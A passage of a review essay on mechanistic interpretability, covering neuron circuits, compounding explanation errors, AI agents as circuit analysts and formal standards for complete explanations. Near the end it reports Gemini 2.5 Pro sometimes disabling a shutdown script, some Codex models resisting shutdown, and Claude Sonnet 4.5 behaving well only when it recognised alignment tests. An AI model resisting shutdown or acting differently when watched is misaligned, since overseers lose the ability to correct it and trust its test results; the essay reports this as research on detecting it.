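| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these six layers are enough to preserve most predictions. However, the test left the attention heads and the other 26 MLP layers intact. It therefore shows what the six layers contribute after "an" but doesn't explain how the model chooses "essential" over "important".

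The six neurons can largely replace one another. After the researchers cleared the rest of the six layers, removing any one of these neurons made almost no difference. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The search found thousands of groups, but they cover only a small share of the model's predictions:

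| Layers that a single group must explain | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

In a smaller version of the experiment, groups with shuffled neurons covered about 3% of prompts, while the real groups covered 10%. The 10% figure is generous because a prompt counts as covered if a group explains the contribution of just one layer, and the method explains no layer's contribution for the other 90% or so.

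The groups that passed also tend to do simple things. When a language model sorted 5,281 of them by function, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and fewer than 4% retrieved or computed something. Grammar accounted for 3% of the groups but 15% of the prompts they explain.

The unexplained prompts may involve mechanisms that the search could not detect. The search covered only the last token, so it missed any computation that starts at an earlier position. At each setting, it also assigned each neuron to only one group, although a neuron may belong to several mechanisms. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on what small groups of neurons can explain.

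### How losses accumulate

Researchers usually test an explanation of one part of a model while the rest of the model runs normally. When they join explanations of many parts, each explanation relies on the others instead of on the real model, so errors can accumulate. Suppose a model has 30 layers and the explanation of each layer preserves 95% of the effect being studied. If the losses multiply, the joined explanation preserves 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the effect. At 99% per layer, it preserves about 74%. Preserving 90% overall would require about 99.65% per layer.

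Attribution graphs provide a rough check on whether losses multiply. Ameisen and colleagues calculated what share of the input to important nodes came from features or tokens rather than error nodes, and calculated the same share for complete paths from the prompt to the prediction. If losses multiply, the share for complete paths should equal the share per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

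| Replacement for the MLP layers | Share per step | Average number of steps | Expected share for complete paths | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 80% | 2.3 | 60% | 61% |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 78% | 3.7 | 40% | 37% |

The close match may be partly luck, because the numbers of steps and the shares don't come from the same example. But the rows still show that the method with longer chains explains much less of the whole, even though both methods explain nearly the same share of each step.

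Real losses may be smaller than in the 30-layer example. Losses compound when each layer works on the previous layer's output, but layers also add directly to the residual stream. If every layer contributed separately to the answer and each explanation missed 5% of its layer's contribution, the total loss would be 5% regardless of the number of layers. Errors in different directions can also partly cancel, and later components may compensate for missing ones through self-repair.

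The combined errors may also be larger. An error in one layer gives the next layer an input it would not normally receive, and the explanation of that layer may not hold for such inputs. A small error can also change which tokens an attention head attends to, so that it copies the wrong information. If the explanations all leave out the same kind of thing, their errors will add up instead of cancelling. Proofs about a network have to allow for the worst of these cases, so their guarantees can weaken even faster.

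Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this growth when they compared the effects of changing activations in the replacement model and in the original. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions.

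In another test, the researchers left out the error nodes and ran the replacement on its own. For a small 18-layer model, the best transcoder's reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, and the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

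### Many rules instead of an algorithm

Small networks can do modular addition with a short algorithm, and explanations would be easier to join if every ability worked this way. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that ordinary arithmetic in large language models does not. They studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers are enough for most of the model's performance on one operation.

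Each neuron seems to follow a simple rule. One activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose a second neuron promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers between 130 and 165. The right answer, 158, is the only number that all three promote. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

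They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in a certain range". Removing all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule should apply, and by less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy fits the explanation, because other rules still supported the right answer. More rules applied on prompts the model got wrong than on prompts it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. But on the prompts it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

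If this is the whole mechanism, a full account of it has to be long. "The model subtracts" describes the result but doesn't predict the mistakes, which depend on the strengths of many separate rules. With 3,200 neurons for each of four operations, the account could need up to 12,800 entries. Some neurons serve more than one operation, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. The list may still be easier to understand than its length suggests if many neurons follow the same rule for different ranges, because one description could then cover them all, with a table of their ranges and strengths.

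Ameisen and colleagues found similar but more organised rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is around 92, while another combines the final digits 6 and 9 to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the second pathway but left most of the first intact, and the model answered 98. The researchers describe this as a graph of heuristics, in which simple rules feed into more precise ones.

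The separate rules may have a more compact description. Feucht and colleagues traced the circular mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, which carry out a form of base-10 addition. Some of the rules may be partial views of this mechanism, since a neuron that activates for every result ending in 8 follows a wave with a period of 10. Others, such as features for numbers that start with certain digits, don't fit this description. Nikankin and colleagues also themselves defined the kinds of rules, and counted a neuron as matching a rule if the overlap was above 60%. Researchers would end up with a collection of rules whether the model had no algorithm or had one they hadn't recognised.

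### AI agents as circuit analysts

All of this takes a lot of human work. Researchers still group the features in attribution graphs by hand, and they make mistakes even in arithmetic, where they can check a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought, based on examples in ordinary text, that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. Features related to refusing a request are much harder to tell apart. Olah has long suggested that AI systems may have to do the interpreting, and in 2026 researchers measured how well these systems do it.

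Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained, including two for the indirect-object task. Each circuit had 8 to 64 components. The agent could examine attention patterns, project activations onto the vocabulary and patch activations between prompts of its own design. It used these tools about 14 times per component before settling on an explanation, and another run of the model then grouped components with similar roles. The results were often close to the published explanations but didn't match them consistently. The agent did no better overall than the same model answering straight away from a fixed set of experimental results.

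A match with a published explanation is weak evidence that the model analysed the circuit, because the paper may be in its training data. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model had memorised at least one of the circuits, and it could guess the explanations of others from superficial clues. They propose testing whether components with the same description can replace one another, which requires no published answer.

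*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reduces the risk of memorisation by using 84 circuits from small transformers trained to follow known programs. An agent receives a circuit and a few examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, the agent observes the activations, proposes a role, tests that role by intervention, and tries again if the test fails. It then assigns each component one of five labels and describes what the whole circuit does.

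| Model | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores make the agents look better than they are, because an agent that gave every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time. Writing descriptions is a harder test, and the best average score is only a little above 0.5, the score for a partly correct description. The circuits also have only about two components on average. On a larger circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly, although it might have known the published answer. Developers have since released stronger models, so these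 scores are probably out of date.

The stronger models usually based their first guesses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong when testing those guesses, through incomplete plans, faulty code or guesses they never resolved. This fits what Tan (2025) said in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that agents can already run the experiments and the bottleneck is now deciding whether to trust their results. He is developing a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated and whether its findings generalise.

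Human explanations need the same checks. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

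## What counts as a complete account

Researchers who combine explanations of parts into larger accounts need a way to tell when an account is complete. That depends on which inputs it covers, how accurate it is, how much detail it gives and who has to understand it. An explanation can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, as two earlier examples show.

| | Modular addition in a small transformer | Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small |
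|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All 12,769 pairs | A sample of web pages |
| Accuracy | Replacing most neurons with formulas hardly changes the loss | 76.9% of the head's effect, or 45% by another measure |
| Detail | The waves that neurons follow, but not how the MLP layer computes its output | What the head reads and writes, but not how strongly it attends |
| Reader | A person who knows some trigonometry | A person who knows how attention works |

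A list of all the weights leaves out no detail and is enough to calculate the exact output for any input. But it explains nothing, since researchers had the weights before they started. At the other extreme, "the network adds two numbers" is easy to understand but doesn't describe how the network does it. An account therefore has to compress the network while staying accurate. Researchers have proposed several formal standards for this, which differ in how they test accuracy and whether they reward compression.

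### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, proposed a test called causal scrubbing. If some part of a network depends only on one property of the input, then swapping its activation for one from another input with the same property should make no difference. The test works as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of simple steps, and match each step to a part of the network.
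2. For a given input, replace the activation of each matched part with its activation on a random input for which that step gives the same result.
3. Replace everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and measure the average loss.

Redwood's researchers tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. A balanced sequence has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and never closes a bracket before opening it. Suppose a researcher thinks part A of a network checks the first condition, part B checks the second, and the last layer combines the results. To test this on "(())", the researcher could replace A's activation with the one it has on "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket, and B's with the one it has on "((((", which never closes a bracket too early. If the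 explanation is right, the network should still classify "(())" as balanced, even though neither of the other sequences is.

The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed the loss after the swaps and L_random the loss when the output has nothing to do with the input. If these are 2, 2.6 and 5, the score is 80%.

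Causal scrubbing is a demanding test for a specific explanation, and even the sparse circuits of Gao and colleagues don't fully pass it. But a researcher who claims that everything in the network matters and that no two inputs are interchangeable never has to swap anything, and so scores 100%. The test therefore can't rule out the list of weights as an explanation. The score can also hide errors because it averages the loss over inputs. If the swaps raise the loss from 1 to 2 on half of the inputs and lower it from 2 to 1 on the other half, the score is perfect even though the explanation is wrong about every input.

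### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes changes that should not affect the network's answer, whereas *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses changes that should alter it in a predictable way. A researcher writes down an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and makes the same change to both. If the algorithm is a good account of the network, the two outputs should agree.

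Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researcher runs both on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. In the second run, S is 9. Inserting this value into the algorithm's first run gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then takes the activations that supposedly hold S from the network's second run and inserts them into its first run. The network should also answer 12. If the network adds y and z first, nothing in it holds x + y, and it will usually give a different answer. The algorithm's score is the share of such swaps for which it and the network agree.

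Researchers seldom know in advance where a network holds S, so later versions of the method search for the place that gives the highest score, which makes the test easier to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search allows arbitrarily complicated translations from activations to variables, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. For the indirect-object task, they got a perfect score on the test using language models with random weights. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so the score must have come from the translation.

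The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, for instance by requiring each variable to be a direction or a small group of directions. The result then depends on the disputed assumption that the network represents things this way.

### Compact proofs

Both tests use a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks. They judged each proof by how close its bound comes to the true accuracy and by its length, meaning the amount of computation it takes to check.

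The length of the proof matters because anyone can prove a small network's exact accuracy without understanding it, by trying every input. A researcher who understands the network should be able to skip most of this work. Unlike the previous two standards, this one therefore rewards compression.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest number from a short list. A proof that tries every list of four numbers from 0 to 63 has to check 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cases. But the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof that uses this only has to check the largest number against its worst-case competitors, which reduces the work to on the order of 64³, or 262,144, cases. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number, so they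 don't have to check the attention scores individually.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding described the network more faithfully. But the shortest proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy than the longer ones. The researchers attribute this to what they call compounding structureless errors. Describing the main pattern in a matrix leaves a small remainder with no pattern. A short proof can't include a check of every entry in this remainder, so it must use a worst-case bound.

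For example, suppose that 100 leftover terms each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to a logit. If their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1 (√100 × 0.1), but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't rule one out. Each further layer adds leftover terms and amplifies the earlier ones. Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition, where the error bound they could prove was far larger than the error they measured.

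### Better than sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the work on compact proofs. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes that work as part of an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. ARC's own standard uses estimates instead of proofs. Someone making an estimate can treat the 100 leftover terms as independent and expect their total to be near zero, unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The estimate may be wrong, but it doesn't have to allow for the worst case, as a proof does.

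The usual way to estimate how often a network is right is to run it on random inputs and count. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets this as the baseline. An explanation is good enough if a program that uses it can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately for the same amount of computation:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The program may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the squared error expected from that many random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the program has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples. ARC conjectures that every network has a suitable explanation that is not much longer than the network itself, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

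The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", which means that the program deduces it from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The program then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic program may revise its estimate only for the inputs it has tried, so its average has to be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone gives it an explanation of why the network keeps returning 1. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in June 2026, says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

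ARC cares about this because sampling is of little use for rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take only about 3 million.

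An explanation could pass this test by containing the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, picks its value at random, and requires the program to estimate the average for that value. An explanation of reasonable length can't list the answer for every possible value.

By this standard, a network could have a full explanation that no person understands, because only the program has to be able to use it. ARC expects that explanations of real networks will be about as large as the networks and may be just as incomprehensible to people.

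### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

To show how far the field is from any such understanding, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of very small networks that perform simple tasks, the largest of which has 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes its work on three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

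| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Roles for 5 of 16 neurons, but no competitive estimate of accuracy |

The smallest network has two neurons. ARC's researchers understood it well enough to write a version by hand that is always right. After each number x, the neurons p and q change to

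p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x)

q′ = ReLU(p − q − x)

The two neurons' values, p and q, start at 0. At the end, the logit for the first position is p − q and the logit for the second is q − p. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first input and (2, 0) after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained version is slightly off. The difference between its two logits is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four of the regions, the network is right because the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate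 this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete using surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts the explanation relies on are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. A fact with a 50% chance of being true by accident adds 1 bit. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights add 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the weights. ARC considers it plausible that 40 bits meets this criterion, but has no exact figure for the amount of selection in training.

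Going through regions one by one would fail on a deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for the 32-parameter network, and looked for features in the 432-parameter network, as researchers do in larger models.

For example, neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the list begins 3, 5, 2, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sums are 3, 5 and 5. Three other neurons compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of them leave out one recent number when computing that maximum. This is useful because the maximum falls only if the omitted number was the largest,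 and it then falls to the second-largest.

The researchers extended this idea into a handmade network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of its neurons have no known counterpart in the trained network. The other 11 trained neurons mostly have many strong connections. Nobody has worked out how the small errors in the descriptions add up, either. The handmade network therefore shows how a network could do the task but doesn't explain why the trained network is as accurate as it is.

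Matching sampling is hard even for a network this small. Running the network 10,000 times takes almost no computing power and typically gives an estimate that is off by only 0.2 percentage points, yet ARC would still regard a mechanistic estimate that does as well on this network as a major breakthrough. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers full explanations of these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.

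### Networks that nobody has trained

ARC has had more success with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over random inputs, without running the MLP.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculate how the activations in each layer are distributed and use this to work out the distribution in the next. Suppose a neuron receives 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard bell curve. Its input then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. After a ReLU, the average is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers, the neurons' activations are no longer independent or exactly bell-shaped in distribution. The researchers correct for this with cumulants. The first cumulants are averages, variances and covariances,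 and the later ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The researchers also proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width when the required accuracy is high enough.

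However, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that these methods break down as depth grows. The June 2026 announcement invited outsiders to do better, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best results in that phase came from careful sampling, according to jamesrahenry's blog post *predicting a network without running*. The second phase used wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gave the deadline as 17 October 2026.

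Random networks have no learned structure to explain, so studying them leaves out the part of the problem that interpretability researchers care about most. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder. ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to give an estimator a description of learned structure.

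In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director separates two bets behind this work. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the network. An account that meets ARC's standard could therefore exist for every network but be too hard to find.

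### When several explanations fit

In principle, more than one explanation could meet all these standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

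A network can compute XOR with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a + b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might say that h₁ counts the true inputs and h₂ corrects the count when both are true. Another might say that h₁ detects "at least one", h₂ detects "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". Both descriptions fit every possible input.

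These two descriptions hardly conflict, since the second is a coarser version of the first. Méloux and colleagues found disagreements that were harder to reconcile. Different sets of neurons in one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and the same set could fit different logical functions. Several algorithms also passed the swapping test of causal abstraction on the same network, and one algorithm could pass it in several places in that network. Some of this ambiguity probably comes from the tasks, because a function with only four possible inputs doesn't constrain an explanation much. But larger networks have far more possible circuits, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear.

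Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation may not have to be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network will do and how it will respond to changes, an engineer can use either. This is less reassuring if their predictions match on every tested input but differ in an untested situation. Researchers then need stricter criteria.

Another reply is to ask only whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test has three steps:

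1. Find the components that play no part in a network's behaviour on a task, and change them to produce variants that should still work in the same way.
2. Check whether the internal representations of one variant are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the second network.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

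The score is 1 − |r − 1|, where r is the average number of times per round that a variant is closer to its own network. If the networks work in the same way, each of the two comparisons in a round should come out like a coin toss, so r and the score should both be about 1. If variants are always closer to their own network, r is 2 and the score is 0.

On the networks that detect permutations, the four sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score can also show when two methods are broadly similar. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. A researcher could then study Pythia-160M and apply the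 explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

For this test, researchers must first decide which components don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues showed that several different sets of components can pass as the circuit. If researchers choose wrongly, some variants may not work in the same way as the original network. A high score also doesn't help them choose between rival explanations of a network, since all of those explanations would carry over to its equivalent variants.

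### Faithful and short

A third reply is to prefer the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that are accurate only about a network's outputs from those that are also accurate about its intermediate steps. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it gives the right activations at each layer for the inputs in question. "Add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" gives the right outputs for the modular-addition network but the wrong steps, because the network rotates points on circles.

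Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that a network's layers may not be the right steps to compare. A network can spread one operation over several layers or fit several operations into one. They propose dividing the network into whatever parts make it easiest to explain and then judging the explanation by the number of bits it takes to describe the network with its help:

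total = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose one explanation takes 1,000 bits and needs 50,000 bits of corrections, while another takes 10,000 bits and needs 5,000. The second is better because its total is 15,000 bits rather than 51,000. A list of the weights needs no corrections, but it is as long as the network. If the explanation is only "It is a mathematical function", it is very short, but the corrections would have to supply all the detail.

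Adding the two lengths would let a researcher trade accuracy for brevity without limit. Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the shortest explanation that reaches a set minimum accuracy. They apply this minimum to each part separately, so a reader who has only the explanation of a part must be able to reconstruct what that part does to within a tolerance ε. This rules out calling each part "a mathematical function", as well as explanations that get the right output by the wrong steps.

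They argue that a reader could then recover the behaviour of the whole by putting the explained parts together. This is certain only if the tolerance ε is zero. Otherwise, errors can build up from part to part, as they do when researchers join explanations of layers.

An explanation's length is even harder to define than its accuracy, because it depends on what the reader already knows. Describing the clock algorithm takes a line or two for a reader who knows trigonometry, but several pages for one who doesn't. Gauderis and colleagues rewrite the network in simpler parts without changing what it computes, and use the length of that version as a substitute. They give conditions under which shortening it also shortens the explanation for a person. Those conditions come from theory, and people may find a slightly longer explanation easier if it uses familiar ideas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge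 a deeper assumption they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that the explanations researchers are looking for exist in a form people can understand.

### Completeness in the philosophy of mechanisms

Philosophers of science had discussed the same problem in biology. In *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver (2007) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. He calls an account with gaps a sketch. The gaps are easy to miss when scientists cover them with words like "process" or "encode", which name a job without explaining how it is done. "The MLP layers look up the athlete's sport" is a sketch. An ideally complete account would describe every relevant part and activity and how they are organised.

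Craver proposes that a part is relevant to a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and producing the phenomenon changes the part. A name mover head in GPT-2 Small meets both conditions. Ablating it affects which name the model predicts (though other heads compensate), and giving the model a sentence with two names changes what the head attends to.

Craver and David Kaplan (2020), in *Are More Details Better?*, add that relevance depends on the exact question. The indirect-object circuit may be a fairly complete account of why GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not of why it predicts a name at all. This also gives another reason to reject the list of weights, which contains every relevant detail but doesn't separate them from the irrelevant ones.

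Hu and colleagues also argue that even if researchers know what each part does, they still have to find out how the parts depend on one another. Their example is a region of the mouse brain that stays active while the animal waits to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the left or right half of this region, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, activity did not recover before the wait was over. Each half can therefore maintain the plan for the movement and restore the other half, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one. Interpretability researchers face the same situation when a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

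Hu and colleagues also suggest choosing the level of detail by looking for what stays the same when the details change. Circuits in models of different sizes may follow the same algorithm with different heads. Sparse autoencoders trained several times on the same model may find different sets of features that cover much the same directions. In both cases, the more abstract description is more stable, and a list of particular heads or features would include detail that doesn't generalise.

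Checking whether an explanation holds across training runs could settle some disputes between rival explanations, since one that holds for only a single run is a poor candidate for a general account. But stability isn't enough, because a method with a consistent bias also gives consistent results. The coset account of permutation networks, for example, fitted network after network although it was incomplete.

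## Whether full understanding is the right goal

An interpretability team can judge its work by how much of a model it has explained or by what the explanation allows people to do. In December 2025, the team at Google DeepMind announced a move from the first standard to the second, and a year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal of full understanding. All of them have worked closely with the methods, so they disagree mostly about what to expect from those methods and what to do first.

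### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the first of these changes. The team used to aim for near-complete reverse engineering, in the hope that it would eventually help with the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They now say this goal still feels far out of reach. They prefer to start from a safety problem and look for a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that would be real evidence of progress on that problem.

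A proxy task can still be about understanding. For example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind's team likes this exercise but points out that the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could help find the goal.

The change grew partly out of the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team learned more once it tried using autoencoders for particular tasks.

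The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when it was warned that it would be shut down before it finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, though its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

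### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic couldn't easily write more convincing tests, because the model could also recognise text written by a language model.

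Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by using a steering vector. As Nanda describes the method, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference from the activations during the alignment tests:

v = a_test − a_real

h′ = h − αv

where h is an activation during a test and α sets the strength of the change. If a_test is (3, 1) and a_real is (1, 1), then v is (2, 0), and with α = 1 an activation of (4, 5) becomes (2, 5). With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

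The 8% shows that the original tests had stopped working, but it may not be the rate in ordinary use. The vector only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. It might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. One check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

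Nanda concludes from this case that decomposing the model into parts contributed essentially nothing. Autoencoder features did no better than the simple difference. The steering vector does rely on the assumption, common in bottom-up work, that models represent concepts as directions, but using the vector required no knowledge of circuits.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had been the company most committed to the original goal. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the aim to a highly accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He thought recent breakthroughs gave it a real chance of success.

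Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

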